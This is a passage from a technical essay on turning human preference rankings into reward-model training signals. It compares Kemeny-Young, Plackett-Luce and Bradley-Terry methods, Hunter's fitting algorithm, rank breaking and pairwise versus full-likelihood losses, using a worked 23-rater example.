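These limits rule out little when raters disagree a lot. The worst order for the 23 raters, A, C, B, has 39 disagreements, only 1.3 times the minimum, so it would meet every limit in the table except the last. In practice, the simple methods do much better than their guarantees. In Ali and Meila's experiments, Borda was never more than 2.5% above the optimum, and local search, which moves one item at a time to a better position, often reached the optimum about 100 times faster than the integer program. But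 two orders with similar total disagreements can be very different.

### Hard cases are often unclear ones

Agreement among raters makes the search easier. Meilă, Phadnis and colleagues (2012), in *Consensus ranking under the exponential model*, show that an exact search that could take m! steps in the worst case becomes manageable when the rankings cluster around one order. Ali and Meila found that the hard cases were those without a consensus, where the rankings were close to random or came from groups with different orders. In the extreme case where half the raters submit one ranking and the other half submit its reverse, every possible order is a Kemeny-Young ranking.

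They argue that without a consensus the ranking is too sensitive to small changes in the data to be meaningful. In one of their simulations, the order that had generated the data had about 6% more disagreements than the best order found, so reducing disagreements further had fitted noise. The pooled ranking of the 23 raters is similarly sensitive. One more rater with the order C, A, B would tie that order with B, C, A, and a second would put C first.

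This weakens the computational objection, because the cases that take longest to solve are often ones where the exact answer is least informative. In such cases, Ali and Meila advise users who want to summarize people's preferences to report that no single ranking fits and to look for groups whose members agree. A developer who needs one training signal still has to choose a compromise, but whether it is exactly optimal matters less than whether a compromise is appropriate at all.

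### Small sets of responses

Raters usually rank only a handful of responses per prompt, and OpenAI's collective alignment participants ranked four. Even for nine responses, dynamic programming only has to process 512 subsets of them. Doing this for 100,000 prompts takes about 230 million steps, which an ordinary computer can finish in seconds. Having three thousand raters instead of three would not change the computing time much.

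So I don't think worst-case complexity is a good reason to reject Kemeny-Young for pooling the rankings of one prompt's responses. The objection is stronger for a single ranking of several thousand items, such as policy proposals. With 5,000 items, the integer program would have about 42 billion cycle rules, and raters would have compared only a small fraction of the 12.5 million pairs. Human feedback rarely needs such a ranking, because raters compare responses to the same prompt and each prompt can have its own order.

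### Misordered pairs as a training loss

A reward model creates a different problem because it has to score responses that no rater has seen. The order must therefore come from a function r(x, y) whose parameters are shared across all prompts. The developer cannot choose the best order for each prompt separately, because changing the parameters to correct one pair may reverse a pair for another prompt.

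The natural way to extend Kemeny-Young to a reward model is to choose the parameters that misorder the fewest pairs, where a pair is misordered if the response the rater preferred gets the lower score. If the model can give each response any score, this count is the number of disagreements that Kemeny-Young minimises. A linear model with a separate feature for each response can produce any order, so the general problem remains NP-hard even for linear models.

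Gradient-based training also can't minimize the count directly, because a small change in the parameters usually doesn't reverse any pair, which leaves the count unchanged and its gradient at zero. Bradley-Terry training replaces the count with the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the preferred response's score minus the other's.

| Score gap | Misordered pairs | Logistic loss | Fall in logistic loss per unit of extra gap |
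|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 4.02 | 0.98 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The logistic loss always has a slope, and it is convex in the scores, so any local minimum over the scores is also a global one. The loss divided by ln 2 is at least as large as the number of misordered pairs, so a very low loss guarantees that few pairs are misordered. This guarantee is weak when raters disagree. If they split seven to three, the lowest possible average loss is 0.61, which guarantees only that at most 88% of the pairs are misordered, when the actual share is 30%.

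The two losses can also lead to opposite models. Suppose a reward model looks only at length and adds w points for every 100 words. In three comparisons the preferred response is 100 words longer than the other, and in a fourth it is 1,000 words shorter. Any positive w misorders one pair and any negative w misorders three, so minimising the number of misordered pairs favours longer answers. The logistic loss also depends on the size of the score gaps, and a positive w would give the fourth pair a gap ten times as large as the others and in the wrong direction. This loss is lowest at about w = −0.16, which favours shorter answers. Counting misordered pairs gives the better result if the fourth rater clicked the wrong button. But if the rater was reacting to an absurdly long answer, the logistic loss reflects useful information, though a model with only one feature can't express it well.

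One compromise is to replace the count's sudden step with a smooth S-shaped curve, as in Soft Condorcet Optimization, a recent method that Phung and Hamel cite. Because the curve levels off, it limits the influence of any one comparison, but it is not convex. In the length example, the loss 1/(1 + e^gap) has a local minimum near w = −0.24, where the total is about 1.76. The total falls towards 1 as w becomes large and positive, but training that starts at w = 0 moves in the negative direction and gets stuck at the local minimum.

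The logistic loss loses part of its advantage with neural reward models, because it is convex in the scores but not in the network's weights. Training is then not guaranteed to find the best parameters, whether it minimizes the logistic loss or the number of misordered pairs. The logistic loss still has a useful slope on badly misordered pairs, where an S-shaped approximation to the count flattens. Developers do use the count itself for evaluation, since a reward model's accuracy on new comparisons is one minus the share it misorders.

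### An order without score sizes

Even a perfect Kemeny-Young ranking leaves reinforcement learning without the numbers it needs. The policy objective weighs average reward against the KL penalty, so the size of each reward difference matters. The order B, C, A could become rewards of 2, 1 and 0, or of 1, 0.9 and 0. If the three responses start out equally likely and β = 1, the ideal policy produces them with these probabilities:

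| Rewards for B, C, A | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 1, 0.9, 0 | 44% | 40% | 16% |

Equal spacing assumes that each step down the ranking lowers quality by the same amount. Using the same spacing for every prompt also assumes that the best of four near-paraphrases is as far above the worst as a safe answer is above a dangerous one. Azari Soufiani and colleagues criticise Condorcet's model for ignoring strength of preference in the same way.

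Majority margins cannot be used as reward differences when there is a cycle. B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7, which would put B 10 points above A, but A beats B by 1. The probability that each response is best avoids this contradiction, but it measures certainty about the order, not quality. At p = 0.6, B's probability of being best is 55% with the 23 raters. Duplicating every ranking would raise it to 77%, although the responses and the proportions of raters preferring them would not change.

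A developer could avoid rewards by fine-tuning the language model on the top response for each prompt. This requires only the ranking, but it treats a narrow winner and a unanimous one alike, and it ignores how bad the other responses are.

A developer could instead compute the Kemeny-Young ranking for each prompt and then fit a Bradley-Terry model to the pairs it implies. But this discards the dissenting votes, so B beats C and A in every training record. If every response has its own score, raising B's score always increases the likelihood, so no finite set of scores maximizes it. In a neural reward model, the gaps between scores would depend heavily on the model's architecture, any penalty for large scores and when the developer stops training.

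## How does the Plackett-Luce model turn rankings into scores?

A random utility model assumes that each response has a score, so it represents how far apart responses are, which a Kemeny-Young ranking does not. The idea comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who asked in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) why a person who compares the same two handwriting samples several times does not always prefer the same one. He proposed that each sample has a typical perceived quality, and that a person's perception varies around it from one occasion to the next. When two samples are close in quality, this variation often puts them in the wrong order.

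Applied to model responses, this means that response i has a fixed score θᵢ and a rater perceives

Xᵢ = θᵢ + ζᵢ,

where ζᵢ is random noise, drawn afresh for every rater and every response. The rater then ranks the responses by X. Only differences between scores matter, because adding five to every score changes no ranking's probability.

In the paper that founded this approach, Thurstone began with a single observer who judges the same pair many times. Extending the model to a group in which each person judges once also requires assuming that perceived quality follows a normal distribution across people. Thurstone thought this assumption was safe unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements" of the sample. A group of raters is split in this way if 55% like short answers and 45% like long ones, so his warning applies to pooling their judgments.

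### From Gumbel noise to a sequence of choices

The Plackett-Luce model is the case where the noise ζ follows a Gumbel distribution, so the probability that ζ is below x is exp(−e^(−x)). This distribution has a single peak, a longer tail on the high side, and a standard deviation of about 1.28. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) gives a short proof, due to Holman and Marley, that this noise leads to a simple formula for choice probabilities.

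Let vᵢ = e^(θᵢ) be the weight of response i. If ζ has a Gumbel distribution, then T = e^(−ζ) has an exponential distribution, the usual model for the waiting time until a random event. The noisy score becomes

θᵢ + ζᵢ = ln vᵢ − ln Tᵢ = −ln(Tᵢ/vᵢ),

so the response with the highest noisy score is the one with the shortest waiting time Tᵢ/vᵢ. One can picture an alarm clock for each response that rings at random, on average vᵢ times a minute. The rater's favourite is the response whose clock rings first. Clock i rings at time t, before all the others, with probability density vᵢe^(−vᵢt) times e^(−vⱼt) for every other response j. Adding this up over all times t gives

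P(i is the favourite) = vᵢ / (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₘ).

Exponential clocks have no memory. However long a clock has been silent, its chance of ringing in the next second is the same. Once the first clock has rung, the remaining ones therefore start a new race with their old rates, and the second place goes to response j with probability vⱼ divided by the total weight of the responses that are left. The probability of a whole ranking is the product of these choices:

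P(r) = ∏ₖ v_r(k) / (v_r(k) + v_r(k+1) + … + v_r(m)),

where r(k) is the response in position k and k runs from 1 to m − 1. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C, a rater submits the order A, B, C with probability 0.5 × 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.3. A rater following this model picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on until one response remains.

*MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) proves that the formula is consistent across different sets of responses. In the example, the three rankings that put A above B have probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.125, which add up to 0.625. The formula gives the same probability, 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3), when a rater sees only A and B. A developer can therefore combine rankings of different lengths, or rankings of overlapping subsets, in one fit.

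### Two responses

For two responses the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(i above j) = vᵢ/(vᵢ + vⱼ) = 1/(1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

If the noise is instead normal, with the same standard deviation σ for every response, the probability is Φ((θᵢ − θⱼ)/(σ√2)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This is the Thurstone-Mosteller model.

The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone-Mosteller models are hard to tell apart from pairwise data. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C. Under Bradley-Terry the odds multiply, so A beats C with odds of (7/3)², or 84.5% of the time. Under Thurstone-Mosteller the figure is 85.3%. The models differ more when the gap between scores is wide. At five times the gap that gives 70%, the lower-scored item wins about 1.4% of comparisons under Bradley-Terry, which assumes Gumbel noise, and 0.4% under Thurstone-Mosteller,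 which assumes normal noise. Such a win is therefore much stronger evidence against a wide gap under Thurstone-Mosteller.

Yellott also shows that other kinds of noise besides Gumbel can lead to the Bradley-Terry formula for pairs, but only Gumbel noise leads to the Plackett-Luce formula once people also choose among three options. A good fit to pairwise comparisons is therefore not evidence that raters rank three or more responses as Plackett-Luce predicts.

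### A likelihood with one peak

The log-likelihood adds up the logarithms of all the choices that the raters made. If a rater chooses response c from a set S, that choice contributes

θ_c − ln(sum of e^(θⱼ) over the responses j in S).

The first term is linear in the scores. The second, minus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards. For two responses, its second derivative in the score gap is −p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first. With more responses, its second derivative in any direction is minus a variance, which can't be positive either. The log-likelihood is a sum of such terms, so it is also concave. After the fit, sorting the responses by weight gives the most probable ranking, as *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) notes.

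Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove more generally that the log-likelihood of a random utility model is concave in the scores whenever the noise has a fixed shape and a log-concave density, meaning that the logarithm of the density never curves upwards. A ranking occurs when inequalities such as θ_A + ζ_A > θ_B + ζ_B all hold. Each inequality is linear in the scores and the noise together, so a theorem by András Prékopa implies that the probability of the ranking is also log-concave in the scores.

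Normal noise meets the condition, since the logarithm of its density is a constant minus x²/(2σ²). Gumbel noise does too, since the logarithm of its density is −x − e^(−x). The paper also lists Cauchy noise among the cases its results cover, but this is wrong for concavity, because the logarithm of the Cauchy density is a constant minus ln(1 + x²), which curves upwards once x is more than 1 from the centre. Fitting a separate noise variance for each response also loses the guarantee, and the paper does this in the experiments where its normal model fits real rankings better than Plackett-Luce.

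### Scores that run to infinity

A concave log-likelihood may have no maximum at finite scores. If ten raters compare two responses and all prefer the first, the Bradley-Terry likelihood is p¹⁰, where p is the model's probability that a rater prefers the first. This likelihood keeps rising as the score gap grows, because p approaches 1 but never reaches it.

| Score gap | Probability of ten votes out of ten |
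|---|---|
| 2 | 28% |
| 5 | 93.5% |
| 10 | 99.95% |

The mathematician Lester Ford found in 1957 that a finite and unique estimate exists exactly when, for every split of the responses into two groups, some rater ranks a member of the first group above a member of the second and some rater does the reverse. Equivalently, if an arrow runs from X to Y whenever at least one rater puts X above Y, the arrows must lead from every response to every other, possibly through intermediate responses. The 23 raters meet this condition because they disagree about each of the three pairs. Azari Soufiani and colleagues show that the same condition keeps the estimates bounded for other noise distributions.

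Ford's condition can fail in two ways. If every comparison between two groups goes the same way, raising all the scores in the winning group always increases the likelihood. This happened in Hunter's data from the 2002 NASCAR season, where four of the 87 drivers finished last in every race they entered, so Hunter removed them before fitting the other 83. If instead nobody compares the two groups, as with responses to different prompts, the scores within each group can be finite but the gap between the groups is arbitrary. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, an estimate exists if the condition holds inside every connected set of responses, and it is unique only if all the responses are connected.

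Human feedback often fails the test. A single ranking always fails it because the top response never loses. Even when 80% of people would prefer one response to another, four raters will all agree about 41% of the time. With so few judgments, a developer needs something besides the likelihood to keep the scores finite.

The usual remedy is a penalty on large scores. The developer maximises

log-likelihood − (λ/2) · (sum of the squared scores),

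which amounts to starting from the belief that scores lie near zero, with a normal distribution around it. For ten unanimous raters the gap is now finite, but λ determines how large it is.

| Penalty strength λ | Fitted score gap | Implied share preferring the first response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.13 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 3.91 | 98% |
| 0.01 | 5.83 | 99.7% |

One hundred unanimous raters with λ = 1 would also give a gap of 3.91, because only the ratio of raters to λ matters. Azari Soufiani and colleagues remark that a prior belief about the scores is hard to justify in many social choice settings, and it is hard to justify here because the data give no reason to prefer 89% to 99.7%. Weakening the penalty can also make fitting arbitrarily slow, although the error still shrinks by a constant factor at each step (Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou, 2020, *Convergence Rates of Gradient Descent and MM Algorithms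 for Bradley-Terry Models*).

### Hunter's update

No formula gives the best weights directly, so a computer has to approach them in steps. The obstacle is the logarithm of a sum, such as ln(v_A + v_B + v_C), which ties the weights together so that one can't solve for them separately. Hunter removes it with an inequality. For any positive x and y,

−ln x ≥ 1 − ln y − x/y,

with equality when x = y. The right-hand side is the tangent line to −ln x at the point y. The method, called minorise-maximise, repeats three steps:

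1. Take the current weights and compute the total weight on offer in every choice that a rater made.
2. Replace each logarithm of a sum by its tangent line at that total. The result is a simpler function that touches the log-likelihood at the current weights and lies below it, or touches it, everywhere else.
3. Maximise the simpler function. The weights no longer interact, so each has its own solution.

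Moving to the top of the simpler function can't lower the log-likelihood, which is at least as high there and was equal to it at the start. The solution for response t is

new vₜ = (choices that t won) / (sum of 1/(total weight on offer) over the choices that included t).

Multiplying the top and bottom by the old weight gives a form that is easier to read:

new vₜ = old vₜ · (choices won) / (choices the model expects t to win).

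Each update raises the weight of a response that wins more often than its current weight implies and lowers the weight of one that wins less often. The process stops when expected and actual wins agree for every response. Hunter proves that it reaches the unique maximum from any starting point if Ford's condition holds. For pairwise data, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already published the same algorithm in 1929, as *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) notes. *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models* (2010) shows that one can also derive the update by treating suitable hidden variables as missing data, which leads to versions that include a prior.

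### The scores of the twenty-three raters

Each of the 23 rankings contains two choices, the first from all three responses and the second from the remaining two. A response wins one of these choices unless the ranking puts it last, so A won 12, B won 15 and C won 19.

We start with weights of 1/3 each. In the first round, A was available to all 23 raters, which gives it 23/3 expected wins. In the second round, it was still available to the nine raters who had chosen B and the six who had chosen C, which adds 15/2. A's expected total is therefore 15.17. It actually won 12 times, so its new weight is 1/3 × 12/15.17 = 0.264. The same arithmetic gives 0.341 for B and 0.392 for C. Rescaling the three to add up to one gives the first row of weights below.

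| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices won | 12 | 15 | 19 |
| Expected wins at equal weights | 15.17 | 14.67 | 16.17 |
| Weights after one step | 0.265 | 0.342 | 0.393 |
| After two steps | 0.258 | 0.343 | 0.400 |
| After three steps | 0.257 | 0.343 | 0.400 |

Further steps don't change the first three decimals. With A's score set to zero, the fitted scores are 0.29 for B and 0.44 for C. The Plackett-Luce order is C, B, A, whereas the Kemeny-Young order from the same raters' rankings is B, C, A.

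C comes first even though only six raters put it at the top, fewer than for A or B, and 13 of the 23 preferred B to C. It gains from the second round of choices, where all nine raters who put B first chose C over A. Only four raters put C last, against eight for B and eleven for A. The model predicts that 9.2 raters would put C first, and the shortfall from 9.2 to six has to balance C's strong results in second place.

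The evidence for this order is weak. The fitted weights make the 23 rankings only about twice as probable as equal weights would. If the raters had ranked at random, fitting would produce an improvement of this size about half the time.

The result also depends on whether raters are assumed to build their rankings from the top or the bottom. Plackett-Luce assumes they pick the best response first, but a rater could instead discard the worst response first, then the worst of the rest. This is also a random utility model, with the long tail of the Gumbel noise on the low side. Fitted to the same rankings, it gives weights for being discarded of about 0.371 for A, 0.301 for B and 0.327 for C, so the order from best to worst becomes B, C, A. The data are about 1.7 times as probable under the top-down model as under the bottom-up one, a difference far too small to choose between them. Whether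 B or C gets the higher reward here therefore depends on the assumed shape of the noise, though few developers would think of that assumption as a decision about whose preferences count.

### Faster fitting

For a handful of responses, any sensible algorithm finishes immediately, but on larger problems speeds can differ considerably. Hunter fitted the 83 NASCAR drivers in 26 steps, with about 1/66 of the arithmetic needed by a version of Newton's method, which takes fewer steps but does much more arithmetic in each. Newton's method also needed safeguards to make it converge, even though the log-likelihood was concave.

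Maystre and Grossglauser, in *Fast and Accurate Inference of Plackett–Luce Models* (2015), showed how to estimate the weights using a random walk in which a token jumps between responses. Each time a rater chooses response i from a set that also contains j, the rate of jumps from j to i increases by 1 divided by the total weight of that set. The token therefore tends to move towards responses that win often, particularly against strong competition. At the maximum likelihood weights, the share of time the token spends on each response equals that response's weight.

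The rates depend on the unknown weights. A quick version of the method assumes the weights are all equal, computes the token's long-run shares once, and uses these as the estimate. For the 23 raters it gives 0.255, 0.347 and 0.398, which is close to the exact answer. Repeatedly recomputing the rates from the latest shares, and the shares from those rates, leads to the maximum likelihood weights.

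The repeated version took 12 rounds and 7 minutes on 1.1 million pairwise comparisons of about 16,000 YouTube videos, while Hunter's update took 8,680 steps and more than six hours. Both finished in about a second or less on 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi each. Maystre and Grossglauser suspect that Hunter's update slows down when the comparisons connect the items only loosely, because each step passes information only between items that someone compared directly. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) also lists newer updates, each requiring computation per step roughly proportional to the amount of data.

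All of these methods rely on the product formula, which does not hold for normal noise. Instead, the probability of a ranking of three or more responses is an integral over every combination of noisy scores that would produce it. Azari Soufiani and colleagues estimate the scores by simulation, using Monte Carlo expectation-maximisation. Given the current scores, a computer draws many sets of noisy scores that agree with each rater's ranking. It redraws one noisy score at a time from a normal distribution cut off at the noisy scores of the two neighbours in the ranking. Each response's new score is the average of its simulated noisy scores over all raters, and the cycle repeats.

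On election data with 15 candidates, 100 cycles took about 13 seconds per voter on an ordinary computer of the time, so a thousand voters would have taken almost four hours. Computers are faster now, and for four responses they could evaluate the integral directly. Even so, the difficulty of computing Kemeny-Young is a much stronger reason to prefer Plackett-Luce than to prefer random utility models in general.

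### The odds between two responses

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce arrived at the same formula in 1959 without any noise, from an assumption about choices. Let p(i | S) be the probability that a person picks response i from the set S. Luce's choice axiom requires that, for any two sets S and S′ that both contain i and j,

p(i | S)/p(j | S) = p(i | S′)/p(j | S′).

The Plackett-Luce model assumes that the odds between two responses don't depend on which other responses are available. If raters choose B over C with odds of 6 to 5, adding or removing A, or adding a hundred other responses, leaves those odds unchanged. Hunter shows that the model is equivalent to this axiom when a ranking is treated as a series of choices.

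For rankings, the assumption implies that a rater's first choice doesn't help predict how that rater will order the rest. The 23 raters in the example don't behave this way. According to the fitted weights, a rater who puts B first should choose C over A with probability 0.400/0.657, or 61%. All nine such raters did, which would happen about 1% of the time under the model. An artificial example isn't evidence about real raters, but we would expect the same pattern wherever people have different tastes, because knowing someone's favourite answer usually makes it much easier to predict which others they will like.

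Near-duplicate responses are the standard test of the axiom. Suppose half the raters like short answers and half like long ones. If they are offered one of each, they split evenly, so the two responses get equal scores. Now add a second long answer that differs from the first by a few words. Raters who like short answers still choose the short one, and the others split between the two long ones.

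| First choices | Short | Long | Near-copy of long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters, two responses | 50% | 50% | |
| Raters, three responses | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Plackett-Luce with equal scores, three responses | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The odds between the short answer and the original long one have changed from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates the axiom. Switching to normal noise would not help, because three responses with equal scores and independent noise from the same distribution each come first a third of the time by symmetry, whatever that distribution is.

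The independence assumption fails here because a rater who likes one long answer more than its score implies will also like its near-copy more. Thurstone's full law included a correlation between the fluctuations of two samples, which later simplifications set to zero. A correlation that is the same for every pair does no harm, since a rater whose generous mood makes everything look better will still rank the responses in the same order. But a correlation between only the two long answers changes the predictions, and a model that allows for it needs extra parameters to describe which responses resemble each other.

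Plackett-Luce does handle duplication correctly when every option is duplicated the same number of times. Yellott imagines someone choosing between coffee, tea and milk, and then between several identical servings of each. The chance of choosing coffee should not change, and among models with independent noise, only Gumbel noise guarantees this. With normal noise, if 70% of people prefer coffee to tea, offering two cups of each would raise coffee's share to about 74%.

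But the responses raters see usually come from sampling a language model several times, which tends to produce many variants of its most common answer and few of anything else. With the short answer and the two long ones, fitting Plackett-Luce to the raters' full rankings would score the short answer below both long ones, although exactly half the raters prefer it to each of them.

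## How are rankings used to train a reward model?

So far every response has had its own free score, which works when there are few items and many comparisons. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give the example of a public leaderboard where users vote between the answers of 130 language models. The leaderboard had more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model.

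The data for a reward model are far sparser. A rater usually compares each response with only one other, once, so N responses yield only N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N. If each response had its own unconstrained score, maximum likelihood would place the winner of each comparison infinitely far above the loser, and a newly written response would have no score.

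### From free scores to a scoring function

Statisticians met the same problem in sport, where analysts want to rate a team before it has played many matches. In 1973 Springall made each item's score a weighted sum of its known features. For language models, the features can be an embedding φ(x, y), a list of numbers that a language model computes from the prompt and the response. The reward is then

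r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_dφ_d(x, y),

and the likelihood is the same as before, with r(x, y) in place of the free score θ. For pairs, fitting the weights is an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. A neural reward model replaces the weighted sum with a network, and training usually adjusts the features as well.

Because all comparisons are used to fit the same parameters, the model can score a response that nobody has compared. Sun and colleagues prove that a suitable network that takes fixed embeddings as input predicts raters' choices more accurately as the number of comparisons grows. The proof assumes that the true reward varies smoothly with the embedding and that training ends close to the best possible fit.

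### Two losses for one ranking

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used rankings in 2022 to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. OpenAI then split each ranking of K responses into all K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to them, as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) explain in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36.

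OpenAI could instead have used the full Plackett-Luce likelihood. If sₖ is the reward of the response in place k, the two losses for one ranking are:

- **Plackett-Luce:** the sum over places k of ln(e^(sₖ) + … + e^(s_K)) − sₖ.
- **All pairs:** the sum over places j above k of ln(1 + e^(−(sⱼ − sₖ))).

Both need the network to score each response once, and the remaining arithmetic is trivial. Splitting the ranking therefore saves almost no computation.

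The losses push the scores in different directions. In Plackett-Luce training, each choice pushes the chosen response's score up by one minus its predicted probability and pushes each of the other scores down by that response's predicted probability. Suppose a rater submits the order A, B, C when the model scores all three equally.

| Push on the score of | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce, first choice | +2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
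| Plackett-Luce, second choice | 0 | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| Plackett-Luce, total | +2/3 | +1/6 | −5/6 |
| All pairs, total | +1 | 0 | −1 |

All-pairs training treats the middle response as average, but Plackett-Luce training treats it as slightly better than average.

Reward models are still usually trained on pairs of responses. In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues describe the standard pipeline as a Bradley-Terry fit to pairs, including pairs taken from rankings. Çağatan and Akgün (2025) give the same pairwise loss for the usual method in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*. Many datasets contain only pairs, and for two responses the Plackett-Luce and Bradley-Terry losses are identical.

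### How accurate is each estimate?

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao compare the two losses for a reward that is a weighted sum of d fixed features, assuming that raters follow the Plackett-Luce model with some true weights. They measure the error in the weights by how much it distorts the reward differences between responses that raters compared. Leaving aside a small regularisation term, the error after n rankings is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

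- C · √(K⁴(d + ln(1/δ))/(γ²n)) for the full likelihood, with γ = e^(−4M), and
- C · √((d + ln(1/δ))/(γ²n)) for all pairs, with γ = 1/(2 + e^(−2M) + e^(2M)).

Here C is a constant and M is the largest absolute value of the reward that the model allows. Both estimates converge on the true weights, and quadrupling the number of rankings halves each bound. Both bounds are much weaker when M is large, because raters who nearly always agree reveal little about the size of the gap between two rewards.

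The error bound is larger for the full likelihood than for pairs, because it has a factor of K⁴ under the square root, which multiplies the bound by 16 for four responses and by 81 for nine. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao think that this factor comes from a loose proof. They show that the full likelihood has the smaller variance with enough data. It also had the smaller error in their simulations, which used four and nine responses and up to 500 rankings, and its advantage was larger with nine.

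The size of the advantage is easy to calculate in one case. Suppose many raters rank the same K equally good responses and the Plackett-Luce model is true. The variance of the all-pairs estimate, divided by that of the full-likelihood estimate, is then

4(K + 1)(K − H) / (3K(K − 1)), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K.

| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Independent comparisons with the same information | Extra rankings that all-pairs training needs |
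|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 4% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 6% |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 14% |

Splitting short rankings into pairs therefore reduces statistical efficiency only modestly. Treating the pairs as independent evidence is a bigger risk. A rater who puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C, so a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs but carries only about as much information as 12 separate comparisons. If a developer adds up the pairwise losses, a ranking of nine counts six times as much as a ranking of four, although it holds only about three times the information.

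### Too few comparisons

A reward estimate that is accurate on average can still produce a bad policy. Suppose raters compare A with B a thousand times but C with B only once, and that one rater happens to prefer C. The estimate puts C far above B, and a policy that maximises the estimated reward will choose C.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao construct a case with four responses in which this kind of policy falls short of the best one by at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons the developer collects. Their remedy is pessimism. It considers every set of weights that is compatible with the data and judges a policy by the worst of them. For a reward with fixed features, this amounts to

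pessimistic value = estimated reward − f · ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2)(φ_π − v)‖.

Here f is the error bound, Σ records which feature differences the comparisons covered, λ is a small constant, φ_π is the average features of the policy's responses, and v is a reference point, such as the most common features in the data. The deduction is large for responses unlike those that raters compared. In the same four-response case, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

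The failure and the remedy do not depend on splitting rankings, because a comparison of two responses is a special case of a ranking. The deduction is hard to compute with a neural reward model, but Zhu, Jordan and Jiao suggest that the usual penalty for moving away from the base model partly serves the same purpose, since it keeps the policy's responses similar to those that raters saw. Pessimism protects only against missing data. If thousands of raters split seven to three over two responses, the estimate is precise and the deduction is close to zero.

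### Which pairs recover the scores

Rank breaking replaces a ranking with some or all of the pairwise comparisons it implies. A developer might, for instance, keep only the comparison between the best response and the worst, because that contrast is the clearest. In 2013, Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues worked out in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* which selections still lead to the true Plackett-Luce weights as the number of rankings grows. Among the comparisons kept, response i must beat response j with odds of vᵢ to vⱼ.

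Take responses A, B and C with true weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The odds of A over C should be 2.5.

| Comparisons kept from each ranking | Odds of A over C | Recovers the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 2.5 | Yes |
| First place against each lower place | 2.5 | Yes |
| Neighbouring places only | 1.97 | No |
| Each higher place against last place | 3.2 | No |
| First place against last place | 4.0 | No |

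Keeping only comparisons between neighbouring places discards the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A for the pair A and C. A beats C four times as often as it loses to C in those rankings, so the remaining data understate A's lead. Keeping only comparisons between first and last place uses only those rankings and overstates the lead.

*Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) gives the general rule that if the selected pairs compare one place in a ranking with any lower place, they must compare it with every lower place, with equal weight. This is because a Plackett-Luce rater chooses from all the responses still available, so each choice is a win over all the lower responses at once. The rule is specific to Gumbel noise. *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2014) studies other random utility models, and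 for noise with a symmetric distribution, such as normal noise, the safe choice is to keep all pairs with equal weight.

All-pairs training passes the test only when raters submit complete rankings. If raters only flag the worst of three responses, the implied pairs are those in the fourth row of the table, and training on them would give odds of 3.2 no matter how many raters took part.

Khetan and Oh give a larger example with six responses. The rater puts a first, then b, c and d as a group, then e, then f, and also says that b beats c. This implies 13 comparisons, but only six are safe to use: a against the five below it, and e against f. They also show how to weight the safe comparisons for the best accuracy. Using the exact likelihood would avoid the problem, but computing it requires adding up the probabilities of every complete ranking that fits the rater's answer, and the number of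 such rankings can grow factorially.

### Two opposite rankings

With enough data, all-pairs training and the full likelihood both recover the true weights if raters follow the Plackett-Luce model. If raters don't follow it, the two methods can disagree no matter how much data is collected. Suppose one rater ranks three responses A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. All-pairs training gives the three responses equal weights because the raters split evenly on every pair, while the full likelihood gives B about 1.41 times the weight of A or C.

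Every pair is tied at one vote each. Bradley-Terry training with free scores orders responses by their Borda scores, which are equal here, so it gives all three the same reward. Kemeny-Young can't separate them either, since each of the six possible orders disagrees with the two rankings three times in total.

The Plackett-Luce model puts B first. By symmetry A and C have the same weight w, which leaves 1 − 2w for B. Each of the two rankings then has probability

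w · (1 − 2w)/(1 − w).

This is largest when 2w² − 4w + 1 = 0, so w = 1 − 1/√2. The weights are about 0.293 for A, 0.414 for B and 0.293 for C.

B's lead comes from the order of elimination. B takes part in all four choices and wins two, when equal weights would predict 1.67 wins. A and C each take part in three choices and win one, when equal weights would predict 1.17. B's losses in the two three-way choices are weak evidence against it, because an average response loses such a choice two times in three. Its wins in both two-way choices are stronger evidence in its favor.

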